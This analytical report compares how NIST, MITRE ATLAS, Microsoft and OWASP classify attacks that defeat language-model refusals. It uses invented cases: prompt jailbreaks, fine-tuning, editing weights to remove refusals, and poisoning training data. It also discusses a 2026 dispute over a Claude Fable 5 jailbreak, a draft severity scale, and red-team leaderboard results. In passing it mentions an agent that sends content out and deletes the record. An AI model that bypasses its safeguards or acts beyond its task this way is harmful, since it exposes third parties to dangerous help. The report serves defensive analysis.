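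On 31 July 2026 MITRE extended "Manipulate AI Model" to components that come bundled with a model. A downloaded file may contain a template as well as the weights. The template arranges the system instructions and the user's message into the text that the model processes, and an attacker can alter it to insert hidden instructions into every conversation without touching the weights. In the notation used for the six cases, this attack changes s, not θ. But when the template and the weights share one file, altering the template means the file's fingerprint no longer matches the developer's, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that somebody edited the weights. To avoid this mistake, the investigator needs to compare the template and the weights separately with the developer's versions.

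The main label for Farah's attack is "Training Data Poisoning", which covers data for both training and fine-tuning. "Poison AI Model" also applies, because the company trained its assistant on the data she planted. "LLM Jailbreak" is arguable. The assistant now gives answers it should withhold, as the definition requires, but the company changed the weights and Farah only caused the change.

ATLAS also has a label, "Obtain Capabilities", for what Ben did when he downloaded Emil's model and asked it a plain question. MITRE's description includes attackers who acquire "uncensored" models, including ones that someone else has fine-tuned or edited to stop refusing. The label separates Ben's act from Emil's, which is useful when one person alters a model and thousands of others use it.

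### Microsoft: the flaw in the product

Microsoft uses its scheme to sort reports of security flaws in its own products and services. The 2023 announcement, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, sets out three new categories. Inference manipulation changes a model's response to individual requests without changing the model itself. Model manipulation interferes with a model during training, through its data, code or settings. The third category covers working out private information from a model's behaviour and has little to do with refusals.

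This is close to the distinction between x and θ, except that model manipulation covers only the training phase. If somebody edits the stored weights of a finished model, Microsoft classifies this as tampering, an older category that also applies to ordinary software. Fine-tuning and direct edits therefore go into different categories, even though both can remove a model's refusals.

The scheme also depends on who is affected. According to the announcement, a manipulated response that only the attacker sees is out of scope. Microsoft's severity table calls manipulated output a "content-related issue", which the company assesses separately under its principles for responsible AI. If Ana had used a Microsoft chatbot, her method would be inference manipulation, but neither document would count the harmful answer alone as an ordinary security vulnerability.

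This rule makes sense because a security team exists to protect customers from attackers, and a person who tricks a chatbot into answering has not broken into anyone's account. It works less well for refusals, which often protect people who have never used the product. If Ana uses the instructions to hurt somebody, the victim is neither the attacker nor another user.

Carlos and Dina fit model manipulation only loosely. The severity table has a row for poisoned models whose output only the attacker sees, and their private versions match that description. But poisoning in the table means tampering with the training, and Carlos and Dina supplied their own data for versions made for them. Emil doesn't fit at all, because he edited his own copy of a public model and exploited no flaw in any product. Changing weights on a company's server would have been tampering.

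Farah's case is a clear example of model manipulation if someone can prove it. Microsoft requires a demonstrable effect on the final model that would not exist without the poisoning. To show this, the software company would have to retrain the assistant on the same forum data without Farah's conversations and compare how often the two versions refuse. Comparing the assistant with the model before any forum training wouldn't be enough, because ordinary data can weaken refusals too.

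### OWASP: the risk to an application

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications lists risks for people who build products on language models. In the 2025 edition, the first entry, LLM01, is prompt injection. The security company SecureLayer7 notes that this entry covers jailbreaking. Data and model poisoning has its own entry.

In effect, a builder using these two entries considers what reaches the model while it is running and what went into it beforehand. Ana's case belongs under prompt injection and Farah's under poisoning. Carlos, Dina and Emil used no manipulative prompts, so poisoning is the closer entry for them, but the term normally implies a victim who did not want the change. The label fits better when a company builds a product on Emil's model without knowing that he edited it.

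NIST defines "prompt injection" more narrowly than OWASP does. For NIST, a prompt injection exploits the way an application combines untrusted text with instructions from someone with more authority, such as the application's designer. A user who sends a manipulative prompt to a model with no such instructions therefore carries out a direct prompting attack, and perhaps a jailbreak, but not a prompt injection. OWASP would classify the same attack as a prompt injection.

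Microsoft's announcement used "command injection" instead of "prompt injection", on the grounds that inserting text into a prompt is harmless unless it substantially changes what the model does. Its severity table, however, uses "prompt injection".

### The six cases under all four schemes

In this table, "loosely" marks a label whose definition the case only partly meets, and "also" marks an additional label.

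| Case | NIST | MITRE ATLAS | Microsoft | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: manipulative prompt | Jailbreak | LLM Jailbreak; also LLM Prompt Injection | Inference manipulation, but assessed as a content issue | Prompt injection |
| Carlos: harmful examples | Fine-tuning circumvention | LLM Jailbreak; also Poison AI Model | Model manipulation, loosely | Data and model poisoning, loosely |
| Dina: harmless examples | Fine-tuning circumvention | LLM Jailbreak; also Poison AI Model | Model manipulation, loosely | Data and model poisoning, loosely |
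| Emil: edited and published model | Fine-tuning circumvention, loosely | LLM Jailbreak; also Poison AI Model | None | Data and model poisoning, loosely |
| The travel company: accident | None | None | None | None |
| Farah: planted conversations | Data poisoning | Training Data Poisoning; also Poison AI Model and arguably LLM Jailbreak | Model manipulation | Data and model poisoning |

The schemes agree best about Farah. They agree fairly well about Ana, although Microsoft would pass her case to a different team.

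Carlos and Dina have the same labels in every column. A provider that screens training data but records only these labels could not tell from them how often its screening had failed.

The row for the travel company is empty because all four schemes cover only attacks or security flaws. The company's model may refuse as rarely as Dina's, and a criminal who finds it could misuse it in the same way. An organisation that tracks incidents only with these schemes will miss such accidents or record them as attacks.

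### The dispute over the word "jailbreak"

The published definitions classify Dina's case differently. MITRE would call it a jailbreak, because the model gives answers it should withhold. NIST would call it fine-tuning circumvention, because Dina used control of the weights and not just a prompt. Guo's group, who developed the method, say the method isn't a jailbreak, because their 1,000 training examples contained nothing harmful.

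All three descriptions of Dina's case are accurate and compatible with one another. The disagreement is over which fact the word "jailbreak" should express, and it also depends on the date. The paper by Guo's group appeared in January 2026. Under the older ATLAS wording in CIRCL's copy, MITRE's catalogue would also have excluded the method from jailbreaks, but for a different reason, because it used no crafted prompt.

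It also matters whether the user meant to defeat a safeguard. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack "intended" to get past restrictions, so a failed attempt still counts, but an innocent question that happens to get a dangerous answer does not. MITRE's definition also includes an adversary but emphasizes getting the forbidden output.

This became a practical question in June 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, discussed the "jailbreak" that got Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 banned under an export control. He cited an account by Kate Moussouris, a security specialist, which confirmed that it was a prompt beginning "fix this". Those words don't look like an attempt to defeat a safeguard, but the prompt is a jailbreak under NIST's definition if the person chose innocent wording to get forbidden help. If the person only wanted something fixed, the definition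 doesn't apply, and the fault lies in what the model was willing to do when asked plainly. A government that acts on reports of jailbreaks needs to know which of these happened, and it can't tell from the text of the prompt.

When "jailbreak" has its narrow meaning, a reader knows at once that the weights are intact and the next user is unaffected. The wide meaning covers every deliberate defeat of a model's refusals, including by methods not yet invented. Either works if the writer says which one applies, but "prompt jailbreak" is a safer term for the narrow meaning because readers are unlikely to think it includes editing the weights.

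### Which scheme suits which job

MITRE's definition by result is the most useful of the four for counting how often people defeat refusals. It includes prompts, fine-tuning and edits, and the second label shows which cases involved changing the model. It still misses accidents, and somebody has to decide whether to count attacks or harmful conversations. Emil's single edit might reach thousands of people, whereas each user of Ana's prompt has to send it again. The two cases would look equal in a count of attacks, but Emil's might look thousands of times larger in a count of harmful conversations.

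Anthropic faced a similar choice when it studied malicious cyber activity on its service, and it chose to count accounts. It matched 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 to techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. It selected accounts whose activities it knew enough about to label, so the figures may not represent all the accounts it banned. ATT&CK mainly describes what attackers do to their targets' computers, so it would suit a study of what people do with a model's help better than a study of how they got past its refusals.

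NIST's principle is better for choosing controls, because each kind of access suggests a place to intervene. A provider can act on queries, on what customers upload for fine-tuning, or on where it collects its training data. A label based only on the result doesn't show where to intervene. MITRE had widened its definition of a jailbreak, but the defences and examples in PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS entry still mostly suited the old one. The listed defences are guardrails against harmful inputs, guidelines that instruct the model to refuse, and alignment training. None of them would stop Emil, who can run the model without guardrails, write his own instructions and edit away the effect of the training. The four case studies all involve malicious prompts or planted instructions, and none involves altered weights.

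The July release of ATLAS also gives each technique one maturity rating: "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", in ascending order. "LLM Jailbreak" is rated "realized", while "Poison AI Model" is only "demonstrated". Because the jailbreak rating covers the whole entry, it doesn't establish that "realized" applies equally to prompts and to edits of the weights.

Microsoft's principle is the best of the four for routing reports inside a company. A flaw that lets an outsider corrupt a model for other customers needs security engineers, whereas a harmful answer that only the person asking has seen needs people who can judge content. Microsoft still asks researchers to report out-of-scope findings, but through the affected product's own feedback channel.

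Routing reports between organisations is harder. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommends that the US government centralise its intake of new jailbreak incidents. The office responsible would first have to decide what to accept. If it followed NIST's scheme, it would accept Ana's case but not Carlos's, Dina's or Emil's. Under MITRE's scheme it would accept all four, and would need staff who could examine altered weights as well as prompts.

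OWASP's list is most useful before an incident, when a company wants to check that it has thought about both its inputs and its training data. The two entries are too broad to describe an incident in much detail.

### Comparing figures from different schemes

One of the six cases is a jailbreak under NIST's definition, and the count is the same under OWASP's. MITRE's current definition covers four, or five if Farah's case is included, while its older one covers only Ana's. Microsoft's scheme has no category called "jailbreak", so a count by its categories would be zero.

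A change of definition can also create a false trend. Suppose an organisation records 100 prompt jailbreaks and 30 deliberately altered models in 2025, then 90 and 40 in 2026. If it uses MITRE's older definition for the first year and the present one for the second, its reported jailbreaks rise by 30%, from 100 to 130, although prompt jailbreaks fell by 10% and the combined total stayed at 130.

Success rates have the same problem. If a share w of the recorded attempts are prompts, which succeed at rate p, and the rest are changes to the weights, which succeed at rate q, the combined rate is

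R = wp + (1 − w)q

If p = 10% and q = 90%, R is 14% when 95% of the attempts are prompts and 34% when 70% are. R more than doubles, although neither kind of attack has become more effective. A provider that looked only at R might spend money on better prompt filters when the real change was in how many altered models it had counted.

Figures can sometimes be converted from one scheme to another, but often in only one direction. Every successful jailbreak in NIST's sense is also one in MITRE's, so most MITRE labels can be worked out from NIST ones. The NIST label can't be worked out from MITRE's "LLM Jailbreak" alone, because that could refer to Ana, Carlos, Dina or Emil. Microsoft also warns that its categories do not always match those of ATLAS, OWASP and NIST one to one. An investigator who has recorded what changed, what the training data contained and what the person intended can work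 out the label in any of the four schemes, and can do so again when MITRE next revises a definition. Because schemes differ and definitions change, the label should include the scheme's name and release date, for example "LLM Jailbreak, ATLAS, July 2026".

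## Rating how serious the case is

A correct label doesn't show how serious a case is. "LLM Jailbreak, ATLAS, July 2026" applies both to a prompt that gets a chatbot to write an insult and to one that gets it to write working code for attacking a water plant. Some successful bypasses do no harm. For example, Anthropic doesn't try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system instructions, which the company publishes.

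Success rates have the same limitation, because they count every success equally. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) instead grades AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email, by the worst thing they actually did. The scale runs from L0, where the agent does only what its user asked, to L6, where one harmful step leads to a worse one. For example, an agent that sends content to an outside address and then deletes the record of sending it is at L6. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, attacks had a success rate of zero against one defence, but an agent using that defence still took an action beyond the scope of its task. A panel of AI judges mostly ranked the actions as the scale's fixed rules did, but it repeatedly missed the chains of escalating steps.

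In June 2026, developers and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass was. A dispute over one that month took two of the most capable models off the market for more than two weeks.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw. After the US government learned of the researchers' report, it imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, barring foreign nationals from using them inside or outside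 the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had good reason to take the report seriously. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A bypass of all Fable 5's safeguards would have given that ability to anyone with an account. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and officials could not tell from one report whether the researchers had found a small gap or the first sign of a large one. Allied governments had similar worries. According to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026), officials from the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned on 22 June that advanced AI was about to make offensive hacking much more powerful, and called for urgent action.

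Anthropic complied but objected that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Over the next two weeks, the company ran the same tasks on other models. Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and others, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

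Anthropic concluded that the bypass exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. It reached only the "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that Fable 5's filters block so that fewer harmful ones get through. A prompt that reaches only this margin has defeated a safeguard but has not reached the abilities that the safeguard is meant to restrict.

The tests came from the company that most wanted the models back on sale, but outsiders can repeat them because the comparison models were widely available. The tests are good evidence that the Amazon researchers got nothing unusual out of Fable 5. Their greater weakness is that they don't rule out somebody getting something worse by the same method. Anthropic could say only that by 30 June nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. It also reports that CAISI, the US government's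 AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic's description of the bypass as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is also a little generous. Its later list of cyber activities puts developing exploits in a high-risk group that Fable 5 should block, so the demonstration belonged to a dangerous category even though it gave an attacker nothing new.

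Moussouris, a security specialist who disputes that the prompt was a jailbreak, says she was the only outside expert to read the research. According to The Register's *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*, the researchers gave the models open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Known flaws are a poor test of whether a model can find flaws that nobody else can, which fits Anthropic's finding that weaker models did just as well.

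The controls also took the models away from people who were using them for defence. Scientific American gives the example of Mozilla, whose Firefox team had used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find 271 vulnerabilities that were later fixed. The magazine warns that sudden withdrawals may push companies outside the US towards weaker tools or Chinese systems.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. *fables return and fallout*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. If Anthropic's own assessment is right, programmers now face more false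 alarms from a filter built to block a technique that gave attackers nothing new.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic proposed four criteria for rating jailbreaks when it announced Fable 5's return, and said it was developing a shared framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It then published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical).

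| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far a successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would be severe |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
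| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is already public |

Anthropic uses "capability gain" to refer to expertise in hacking and "ease of weaponization" to refer to expertise in handling language models. A jailbreak that only a skilled prompter can operate may still produce output that impresses a professional hacker. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick the one working answer out of ten still needs expert judgement.

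The rater adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. If c, b, w and d are the scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability, then

L = f(c + b + w + d) if c > 0, and L = 0 if c = 0

where f is a table that turns totals into levels. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as serious as a CJS-1. Adding scores on a scale like this works like adding logarithms, so it amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them. That is sensible, since a technique that is twice as useful and works on twice as many targets could do about four times the damage.

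The rule for c = 0 exists because a plain sum would badly misrate some cases. A well-known trick that works instantly on every kind of request, but produces only textbook material, would score points for breadth, ease and discoverability even though it gives an attacker nothing.

Raters may raise the calculated level but never lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output that is dangerous enough on its own, a flaw that nobody can fix soon, and a jailbreak that becomes worse in combination with other open findings. The rule against lowering the level prevents a company from arguing down a finished rating, but the company can still argue for a low capability gain before the rating is finished, and most of the argument is likely to happen at that stage.

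#### The choice of comparison

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produced the same output would have a capability gain of zero and a rating of CJS-0. A severity rating therefore needs a date, because an old rating may be too high.

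By the same reasoning, the Fable 5 bypass would probably be a CJS-0 if the weaker models are the right comparison, which depends on how they respond to a plain request. Suppose two models can each write the same dangerous program, but both normally refuse. If a rater counts each model's ability as already available to attackers, a jailbreak of either one has a capability gain of zero. Both jailbreaks then look harmless, although nobody could have got the program without a jailbreak.

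Anthropic compares a jailbreak with the tools and information that an attacker can already access. The sensible reading is that another model's answer counts only if the model gives it without having its safeguards bypassed. A rater should therefore send the comparison models plain requests and record how often they answer. Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 tests reports what the weaker models could do, which may be more than they would do in response to a plain request.

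### Rating the technique or its consequences

In 2024, Microsoft instead held that severity belongs to a jailbreak's consequences, not to the technique itself. The same prompt might get a text-only chatbot to write a rude poem and an agent with access to a company's accounts to make a fraudulent payment, so a single rating for the prompt would be wrong for at least one of these cases.

Microsoft's approach works well after an incident, when an investigator can see what happened. It is less useful to a developer who has fifty new reports, no victims, and has to decide which to fix first. Anthropic's scale is meant for that decision, so it rates what an attacker could do. Anthropic's response plan partly combines the two approaches. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that somebody is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. Anthropic promises to start deploying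 preliminary fixes for that class as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

People who work on ordinary software flaws have had this argument for years. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws on three of their systems. CVSS scores the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days, and SSVC is used to decide how to respond. The CJS scale combines severity and likelihood into one total, so a very dangerous technique that one trusted researcher is keeping secret could get the same total as a mild one that is widely available online. The developer has time to fix the secret one properly, while the public one needs a quick patch. Anyone who records a CJS level should keep the four scores next to it.

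In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposed its own scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria closely match the capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization in Anthropic's June outline, so the core of that outline carried over. The most obvious change is who is proposing the scale. Anthropic proposed its version just after the government had restricted one of its models, and a rating from a joint body would be harder to dismiss as self-serving. But the Forum's members all sell or release models, and all of them benefit when a jailbreak gets a mild rating.

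### What companies accept as a vulnerability

A finding gets a rating only if a company agrees to look at it. According to Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier model developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for bypasses that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. In its severity table, Microsoft classifies a harmful answer as a content issue if only the attacker sees it.

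Acceptance therefore depends heavily on the subject of the answer. Anthropic's cyber filters don't cover fraud without malware, cheating in games, bypassing captchas or general financial crime, although other filters cover some of these. If Ana's prompt got her a convincing script for defrauding pensioners, the attack would be in the same class as one that got her ransomware, but the CJS scale would have no obvious place for it.

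Within cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups, which also give a rough first idea of how far a bypass went:

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, stealing data | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into systems as part of an authorised test | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
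| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow it, apart from false alarms |

A case's group doesn't settle its severity. The exploit demonstration in the Amazon report was in a high-risk group but provided almost no capability gain. The reverse can also happen. Anthropic counts finding vulnerabilities as low-risk if other models can do it and high-risk if they can't, so the same request could move between groups depending on how good the answer is.

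Companies also decide what happens after they accept a report. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release and has personal contacts at others. Even so, Gleave writes that the labs listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetables for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act. An agreed scale would help only with the disputes over severity. Anthropic has since promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to set up a team that monitors its key reporting channels around the clock, but other companies have no duty to do the same.

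These bounty programmes are a poor fit for Emil's edited model. They exist so that a company can repair its own service, and the developer of a downloaded model has no service to repair.

### The ability that the refusal was holding back

Removing a refusal is only as serious as the answer the model then gives. *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI's evaluation of the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reports that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including cyberattacks, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. A public jailbreak written for the previous model worked without modification. The result earns close to the worst possible rating on breadth, ease and discoverability, but how dangerous it is still depends on whether the model's answers are any better than what an attacker could get elsewhere.

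FAR.AI's researchers use "safety gap" to mean the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. In 2025 they measured it in two open-weight families, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, in models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. The gap grew with model size because the larger models contained more dangerous knowledge.

A simple formula shows why. Let a be the share of dangerous tasks that a model can do if it tries, and r the share of requests it refuses. If refusing has nothing to do with how well the model could have done the task, an attacker gets useful help on a(1 − r) of the tasks. With a′ and r′ for the model after the attack, the gap is

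gap = a′(1 − r′) − a(1 − r)

Suppose a small model can do 10% of the tasks and a large one 80%, and that an attack lowers the refusal rate of both from 95% to 5% without harming their abilities. The share of tasks the small model completes rises from 0.5% (0.10 × 0.05) to 9.5% (0.10 × 0.95), a gap of 9 percentage points. For the large model, it rises from 4% (0.80 × 0.05) to 76% (0.80 × 0.95), a gap of 72 points. Reporting only the refusal rates would make the two attacks look identical.

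The attack method also affects a′. In Halloran's comparison, general performance fell by 13.4% after mixed-data training and 2.2% after refusal-direction removal. If dangerous abilities fell by the same percentages, the large model's gap would be about 62 points after mixed-data training and 70 after refusal-direction removal.

Removing refusals can also make little difference to what a model will help with. Llama-3.1-8B helped with nearly all of Halloran's cyberattack requests before the edit, so removing its refusals added almost nothing there. For an investigator worried about hacking, the original release was a bigger problem than the edit.

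### Whether the scale works for altered weights

Anthropic's draft describes jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". This covers Ana's case but not those of Carlos, Dina and Emil. *Redeploying Fable 5* defined jailbreaks more broadly, as any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards. The draft gives no reason for excluding altered weights, though the issue doesn't arise for a hosted model like Fable 5 because Anthropic keeps the weights. A rater could still try applying the four criteria to a model like Emil's.

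Capability gain carries over well, as long as the rater tests the altered copy itself. Its abilities may be worse than the original's.

Breadth also applies to altered models, but most will score near the top because an edit that suppresses the refusal signal usually affects nearly all kinds of request. A prompt may work on only one kind.

Ease of weaponization could refer to Emil's effort or Ben's. Emil needed suitable hardware and some technical skill to make his model. Ben needed neither skill nor a special prompt to get dangerous answers from it. Anthropic measures effort from the point where the attacker already has the technique. For a published model, that is when Ben has the file, so the rating should use his effort.

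Discoverability has to cover the edited model file as well as the editing method. A trusted researcher can keep a prompt from attackers by keeping it confidential, but keeping an editing method confidential achieves little once attackers can download an edited model.

None of the four criteria measures how long the effect lasts. This omission is reasonable for prompts, because a provider can usually act against them. Anthropic had a new filter ready 18 days after the export controls began. If 100 people a day had used a dangerous prompt for those 18 days, the total would have been 1,800 uses. Patching the original model, however, doesn't stop people from using an altered copy. If only ten people a day used the copy, the total would pass 1,800 uses in six months and reach 7,300 in two years.

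The draft lets raters raise a level when there is "no near-term mitigation", which clearly applies to an altered model that people have already downloaded. But raising the level is optional, so two careful raters could give the same model different levels. A version of the scale for altered weights would need a fifth criterion for how long the effect lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. Emil's version would get the maximum score on this criterion, while Carlos's private version would score low because his provider can withdraw it in an afternoon.

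Altered models can also lower the ratings of other attacks. Once a capable model that never refuses is freely available, attackers already have its abilities, so a prompt that gets the same help from a hosted chatbot has no capability gain and drops to CJS-0. That rating would be accurate, but a company that watched only its own ratings might think its safeguards had improved.

### Ana's case and Emil's case

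The ratings below are illustrative and use the invented cases with some added details. Suppose Ana and Ben, who uses Emil's model, both wanted help breaking into a company's network. Ana used one of the most capable hosted models and, after dozens of attempts, found a prompt that works for one type of attack. She hasn't shown it to anyone. Emil's model is a year behind the best hosted ones but answers almost anything.

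| Criterion | Ana's prompt | Emil's model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High, if experts confirm that the steps work and weaker models don't supply them | Anything from none to moderate, depending on the comparison |
| Breadth | Low | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Low | High |
| Discoverability | Low | High |
| Reason to raise the level | None, because the provider can block the prompt | Nobody can recall the copies |

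Ana's rating depends mainly on the quality of one answer. If a professional hacker reads the steps and finds that half of them fail, the capability gain score falls, and the overall rating drops sharply because the other scores are low. Her rating could also rise without any change to the model or the answer. If she posts the prompt on a forum, discoverability goes to the maximum, and ease of weaponization rises too if other people can get the prompt to work on the first try.

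Emil's rating depends on what the rater compares his model with. Hosted models a year ahead of his could do the same work. If the rater counts that ability as already available, the capability gain is zero and the scoring stops at CJS-0, without considering that his model will be around for years. If the rater counts only what those models give when asked plainly, and they refuse, his model offers something that an unskilled attacker couldn't otherwise get. The capability gain is then above zero, all the other scores are high, and the rater would have a strong case for raising the level further.

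The rater also has to decide how to account for other people's edited models. If fifty similar ones are already online, Emil's adds very little, so a low rating is a fair measure of the extra danger. But the same argument would have applied to most of those fifty, so rating each model separately could give nearly all of them a CJS-0 even though the collection as a whole is dangerous. A rater can avoid this by also rating the collection as a whole, compared with a world in which none of those models is available.

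## Choosing a defence that fits the class

A severity rating helps a provider decide which case to deal with first. The choice of defence depends on what the attacker changed, because a defence protects only the part of the system it acts on. A better prompt filter might have stopped Ana, but a company's filter can't act on the copy of Emil's model on Ben's computer.

### Prompts to hosted models

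Ana changed only the input, x, so the provider controlled everything that could have stopped her. It could have trained the model to refuse more reliably or added better filters, both of which lower the chance that an attempt succeeds. It could have monitored her account and suspended it after the first failed attempts, which reduces the number of attempts. It could also have blocked the prompt soon after it worked, which shortens the time in which other people can use it.

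Training and filters are much stronger together, because a harmful request has to get past both. Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful requests and the model answers 2% of those it receives. If the two fail independently, 0.02% of harmful requests get an answer. If the model's refusals stop working and it answers 98% of those it receives, the figure rises to 0.98%, which is 49 times as high. In practice, combining them helps less than this, since wording that gets past the filter may also get past the model's refusals.

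A test of the whole service can miss the loss of one of these layers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a task, run in the weeks before OpenAI released the model, that asked for help evading safety checks on synthetic DNA orders. Every version with full safeguards refused all the requests because filters blocked them. With the biology filters off, an early version refused only 2.1%, whereas earlier models had refused 100%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even with those filters off. A customer who tested only the finished service would have seen 100% refusals before and after the repair.

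Filters use computing power on every conversation and block some harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the computing needed by filtering in two stages. A small detector that reads the model's internal signals checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger filter. The system adds 3.5% to the computing needed, compared with 150% for an earlier design that ran a large filter on everything, and testers found serious weaknesses in it about 43% less often. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.038% for the earlier design.

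If a safety score counted only refusals, a provider could raise it by making its model refuse everything. Artificial Analysis therefore scores models on both the harmful requests they refuse and the harmless ones they answer, with more weight on the refusals. The same safeguards can also block legitimate users while letting harmful requests through. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco got biological-weapons information out of major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. It adds that safeguards had blocked users including the CDC, the US public health agency.

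### How widely protection differs

In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading hosted models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It combined known techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by an experienced tester. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any one of five areas: biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

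| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The costs apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The zeros also don't show that no combination works. If a share p of all possible combinations worked, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random tries would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The researchers put the number of valid combinations at over 100 million, so hundreds of thousands could work without the test finding any.

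Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. Their automated judges missed about 24% of the attacks that human judges rated successful, but counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate, so the counts measure how easily the safeguards fail, not how much an attacker would gain.

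A newer version of a model is not always safer. The expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly or worse in the other four areas.

According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness in the test belonged to a known class of attack for which other companies already run defences. If so, the gap between the models comes mostly from how much work each company has done. But Anthropic's safeguards do little for a victim if a refused attacker can get equally good help from Grok.

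Later tests still show large differences between models. On Gray Swan's tracker in early December 2026, individual attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%. In a public contest in November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts, because a single success is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak.

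Small rates add up over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

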